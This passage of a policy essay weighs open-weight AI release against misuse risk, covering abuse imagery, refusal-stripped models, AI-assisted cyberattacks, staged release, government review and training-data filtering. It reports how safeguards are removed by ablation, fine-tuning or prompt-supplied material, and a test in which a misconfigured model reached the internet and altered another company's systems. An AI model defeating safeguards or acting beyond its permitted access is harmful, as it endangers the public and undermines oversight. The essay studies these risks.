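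In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery and works to have it removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Casper and colleagues cite the charity's later work and other research as evidence that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery. Showing which derivative made a particular image is much harder than knowing that offenders favour this kind of tool.

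Models without refusals are the easiest to find, because their makers often put "uncensored" or "abliterated" (edited to remove refusals) in the name. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report thousands of them on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. These counts don't measure harm, and some users have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, such as analysing an attack on their own network. Casper and colleagues also mention variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

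*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Information about the attacks came from victims. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used automated hacking software designed for security testing. The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to that software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

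The NCSC identified six of these hacking programs, and one was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission. Martin doesn't name any AI model or give the share of attacks that used open weights. The hacking software is noisy, so defenders can often recognise it. The model it relies on is harder to identify, and an attacker may be able to switch models without changing the rest of the software. This evidence shows that attackers use open models, but it can't show how many attacks would have failed without them.

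In the public accounts of these cases, academics, a charity, victims and a government agency discovered the harms, and none of the discoveries came from a developer's incident report. This is partly because developers couldn't see many of the harms and reporting laws cover few of them. NIST's workshops suggest that lack of interest is another reason. One participant noted that people can fine-tune models to produce child abuse material and that many organisations don't monitor for it.

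All of these methods are more likely to detect harms that leave public traces or have victims who complain. A search of Hugging Face won't find someone using a private copy to write extortion letters, and the recipients may not realise that a model wrote them. The number of harmful derivatives on public sites is therefore a poor guide to the total harm from open weights. It could overstate the harm, since some people download these models and do nothing harmful with them, or understate it, since the worst users have reason to stay hidden.

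### Hosted models leave gaps too

Hosted models are not fully traceable either. The illegal resellers in the NCSC's warning stand between the developer and the attacker. If a reseller serves 500 customers through one account, the developer sees only a single busy account. The developer may close it after an attack, but only the reseller might know which customer was responsible.

Misuse can also be hard for developers to see when it happens through a legitimate company's product. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how people use a model inside another company's product unless that company monitors use and tells them. The company's logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share, and the developer may have promised business customers not to look.

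Distillation can prevent investigators from tracing harm to its source, even when a hosting company keeps its weights secure. Someone can collect a hosted model's answers, train a student model on them, and publish the student's weights. If the student is later used in an attack, investigators who compare weights may identify the open base model it started from but miss the hosted model that supplied the dangerous skill. The base model's developer could then get the blame for an ability its model never had.

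Still, the operator of a hosted model usually has records to search. If the police give it the time of an attack and some of the commands, it may find the account and preserve the conversation, even months later if it has kept its logs.

Open weights do have an advantage once investigators recover the file, because the victim, the developer and a court's own expert can each run the lineage tests and check one another's results. With a hosted model, the victim and the court may have to trust the company's account of its own logs, even when the company could be liable for the damage.

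## Which arrangements ease the conflict, and what do they cost?

Tracing an altered model helps investigators only after someone has used it to do harm. Developers and governments can act earlier by releasing a model in stages, reviewing it before publication, or keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Since developers can't see how people use published weights, others could report incidents instead.

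### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks. Axios reports that the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model became better at exploiting those flaws than Z.AI had aimed for, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Z.AI's own tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

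Z.AI widened access to the model in steps. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then customers could use it through Z.AI's hosted service, and finally anyone could download it. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.AI restricted sensitive exploit features to the vetted partners. It quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety reasons.

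Staged release eases the conflicts over hazardous test results and incident reporting only until the weights come out, because until then the developer can still repair the model and check its own logs.

The two-week delay also gave defenders some time. Z.AI published a ledger of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan other projects' code. If maintainers repaired a flaw before the weights came out, and users installed the repair, an attacker with GLM-5.3 couldn't exploit it on those users' computers. But the delay added only about a tenth to the warning defenders already had, because UK AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking.

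Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, though they don't assign it to one of their three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for effects through whatever feedback it can get |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take precautions | Stages the release, limits access to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offers a hosted model while it evaluates the weights |
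| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and re-evaluates the model. If the weights are already out, others have to reduce the harm |

A developer chooses a zone by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what they could make it do after altering it, and how much harm society could withstand. Tse and colleagues want the developer to make one overall judgement rather than test each factor separately, so outsiders have no score to check.

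It is unclear how a yellow-zone model becomes fully open. Its risk is tolerable partly because the developer limits access, and publishing the weights removes that limit. The developer would need evidence that the model now belongs in the green zone, perhaps because the tests went better than expected or defences have improved. But before it had finished testing, Z.AI announced how long the delay would last. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations, and that it did not specify what result would have stopped publication. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists the model's hacking scores but no results from those evaluations.

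Staged release would be a stronger safeguard if developers announced a condition for publishing the weights as well as a date. For example, a developer could promise to publish them only if altered copies of the model solved fewer than a tenth of the tasks in a government institute's private hacking test. If the model didn't meet that condition, the developer could still sell access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable models for exploiting flaws, and neither plans to publish those models' weights later.

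### Should governments review open weights before release?

UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, but Moonshot was free to ignore the results. A government with the power to block a release could stop a dangerous one while the developer still had the only copy. Government review would also ease the conflict over redaction, because officials could read results that are too sensitive for the public.

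On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Open-weight models appear to be exempt from the White House framework for testing AI models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, attribute this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes a narrower exemption for open-weight models from American companies, which would leave it unclear whether Chinese models are exempt. The White House finalised the framework in August but still hadn't published it on 10 September,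 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The public therefore can't check how far the exemption goes.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues against exempting open weight models from review. He points to a hacking test in which an outside tester's misconfiguration let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.2. The exemption would exclude that model from review because its weights are published, even though publishing them makes its faults harder to correct.

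Some critics consider such a review pointless, since anyone can strip an open-weight model's safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also fine-tune away the safeguards of closed models. This is only partly convincing, because a company that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and close the user's account. A better reply is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. But CAISI took about three weeks to test GLM-5.2 without testing altered copies, so tampering evaluations would be hard to fit into a 30-day review.

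Officials also need a way to stop a model that fails. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects a US ban to keep weights from legitimate American users while attackers abroad download them anyway. MacCarthy answers that US law can reach the large cloud companies and hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which would make a banned model harder to get and run. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The controls should work best for the largest models, because an attacker may have to rent the chips to run them.

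MacCarthy would require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with US safety rules before entering the American market. He hopes this would give China a reason to cooperate on dangerous models. The requirement might influence Chinese companies that sell hosted services to Americans, but it would have less influence on a company that mainly wants people to download its weights for free.

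Congress could make review compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer, compares three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Whether they would cover open weights depends on how the final texts define a release and whether they contain an exemption like the White House's. California's law avoids the problem by counting publishing weights as deployment. Approval in advance suits open weights best, because a later order to block a model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But even a law that clearly covered open weights would be hard to enforce against a company that published them from China.

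The delay may hurt a developer more than the testing does. Z.AI released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, a stronger model, by 27 July. That gave GLM-5.2 about 41 days as the leading open-weight model. If Z.AI alone had waited 30 days for a review, GLM-5.2 would have led for only about 11 days. If every developer had to wait, none would fall behind the others, but a rule that bound only American companies would help their Chinese competitors.

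### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Staging and review do not weaken a model once its weights are public. But if a model never learned the dangerous material, every copy lacks that knowledge until someone trains the copy on it. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names training data selection and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing these risks.

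The most detailed public experiments come from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used facts related to biological weapons that don't explain how to make one. They filtered the training text in three steps:

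1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject.
2. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.
3. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. A more selective version, for the final phase only, used a second program to judge the flagged documents and removed about 5% of the total instead of 9%.

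The second program used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers then had to make sure their test measured knowledge, because always choosing the longest of the four answers on the original test scored 46%. On a version that hid the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance, while on unrelated subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models remained resistant. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

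But the attack was fairly cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 an hour per chip, and used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training. A professional team could afford a much larger attack, and the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop one.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They used 1,000 abstracts from biology papers to generate questions that were hard for non-experts without the abstract and easy with it, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

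O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can use the tool without the model, so the model may add little. That is reassuring for simple facts, but less so for a long project, where a capable model could combine several papers or find the mistake in a failed experiment. This weakness of filtering also helps legitimate virologists, who can give a filtered model the papers it lacks.

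Later work hasn't solved these problems. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to confine chosen abilities to separate parts of a model during training, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the release. Researchers have shown this only on a small scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a frontier model, was still good at hacking even after Moonshot removed hacking data from its training.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than virology because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming. Even if a developer filters the original training documents carefully, later training can still teach the model to hack through practice. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to its model card all of its improvement came from later training.

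### Would a description of the filter help an attacker?

Filtering eases the first conflict by making weights safer to publish, but it can worsen the second by giving developers another reason for secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. A developer might argue that these details would show an attacker what to restore.

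The attack in *Deep Ignorance* is good evidence against that argument. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models on the documents that had supplied the filter's key terms. An attacker with a full description of the filter could hardly have found more relevant material, yet the filtered models resisted the attack.

Disclosure is riskier when an attacker can use prompts instead of fine-tuning. Since a filtered model can make use of a document in its prompt, a list of the removed documents would tell an attacker what to supply. The hazard therefore depends on what the developer publishes:

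| Detail | What an attacker could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Subjects and share of documents removed | Very little, since the dangerous subjects are well known |
| Test scores with and without filtering | How much the filter weakened the model |
| The filter's error rate | That some material got through, but not which |
| Full list of key terms | Which techniques specialists consider important |
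| The removed documents, or a list of them | What to put in the prompt |

Developers could publish a filter's subjects, amounts, scores and error rates at little risk, and outsiders need them to judge whether the filter worked. Vetted researchers could see the terms and documents privately, as with the hazardous parts of an evaluation. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models, but access to the collection of scientific documents behind the filter requires registration. They could be fairly open because their subject was a harmless stand-in. A developer that filtered out dangerous procedures should publish less.

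Complete openness about training data could defeat this division. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* asks developers to consider making their training data available for research and auditing. If a developer filtered a public collection of web pages and published what remained, anyone could compare the two and find the removed documents. Giving auditors private access would avoid that problem, though independent researchers would again have to rely on the auditors.

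### Reports from hosts, businesses and the public

None of these measures lets a developer see what people do with its model after release. In 2024, the Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop on how to divide responsibility for open models among developers, people who adapt the models, hosting services and companies that build applications. The resulting list of 15 measures includes channels for reporting incidents and plans for withdrawing a model.

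Partnership on AI uses non-consensual sexual images as an example. Developers can screen their training data, people who adapt a model can add filters, hosting sites can act against models designed to make such images, and applications can let users report the images. But the more parties share the work, the easier it is for each to assume that another will do it.

A hosting site can act on some reports faster than a developer can. If a researcher shows that a derivative exists mainly for abuse, the site can remove it and check the same account's other uploads. UK AISI notes that stopping downloads can slow the spread of a dangerous model, though this doesn't remove existing copies. A safer replacement may also persuade ordinary users to stop using the old version.

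A site's download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one company's computers may download the same file many times. In early September, Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in the past month and listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, but the number of users is unknown.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look at abuse of their hosted models to infer how people may be misusing downloaded ones. If Z.AI noticed customers using its hosted GLM-5.3 for a new kind of fraud, for example, it could warn banks that people with private copies might be doing the same. A developer that publishes weights but runs no hosted service would have to get such warnings from other companies.

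Many businesses couldn't file a useful report because they don't know which model they use. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. The report groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". A hospital that buys scheduling software may not know that it contains a modified Chinese model. If sellers had to name the model, its version and its base, the hospital could include them in an incident report. Honest sellers could comply at little expense, but these details wouldn't identify the model an attacker used.

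Evidence for this arrangement is mostly indirect, namely that academics, charities and victims have uncovered many of the known harms from open weights. California could make better use of what these people know by requiring officials to review reports from the public as well as from developers. It is not yet known how often officials would be able to trace such reports to a particular model.

Hosting sites could check who downloads the most dangerous models. If Hugging Face kept verified contact details, it could warn everyone who had downloaded a version with a serious flaw. Tse and colleagues see identity checks and usage monitoring by hosting sites and deployers as the main controls left after release. But these controls would end anonymous downloads and burden small sites, and people with bad intentions could still get the models from someone else.

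### Gatekeeping and irreversible release

Advocates of open weights object that these arrangements give a few organisations power over everyone else. Under staged release, a developer chooses which partners get early access. Government review lets officials decide which models the public may have, and filtering lets a company decide which subjects to leave out of a model's training data. Even Tse and colleagues, who want such controls for the riskiest models, say one benefit of open weights is that they spread power beyond a small set of countries and companies.

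Approval requirements also burden large companies less, since a company with several products can wait a month for approval, while a start-up with one model may run out of money. MacCarthy attributes the White House exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. Nvidia has its own interest here, since it sells chips to people who run open models. MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that banning open models as a class would be a terrible idea.

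Others worry about who will supply open models if American companies don't. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority or it will cede the field to China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights (legal protection, usually with conditions). This could ease the conflict with disclosure if developers had to publish tampering evaluations to qualify. Without such a condition, it would encourage releases but not safety reporting.

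Independent researchers lose little from a two-week delay. They lose much more from permanent restrictions, because much of their work requires the weights. Developers could reduce this loss by inviting academics to test early, along with security companies that may also be customers.

Safety advocates object that staged release still ends with weights that nobody can recall. Three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be excessive, because Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench. But K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same benchmark.

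The objections about gatekeeping and cost are strongest for models well below any danger threshold. Developers should be able to publish those without asking anyone. For the few models near a threshold, the safety objection is stronger, because a developer or regulator can end a mistaken delay but can't undo a mistaken release. Governments could limit the gatekeeping by publishing their criteria, setting themselves a deadline and letting developers appeal. The US framework has been a poor start, since developers and researchers can't read the criteria.
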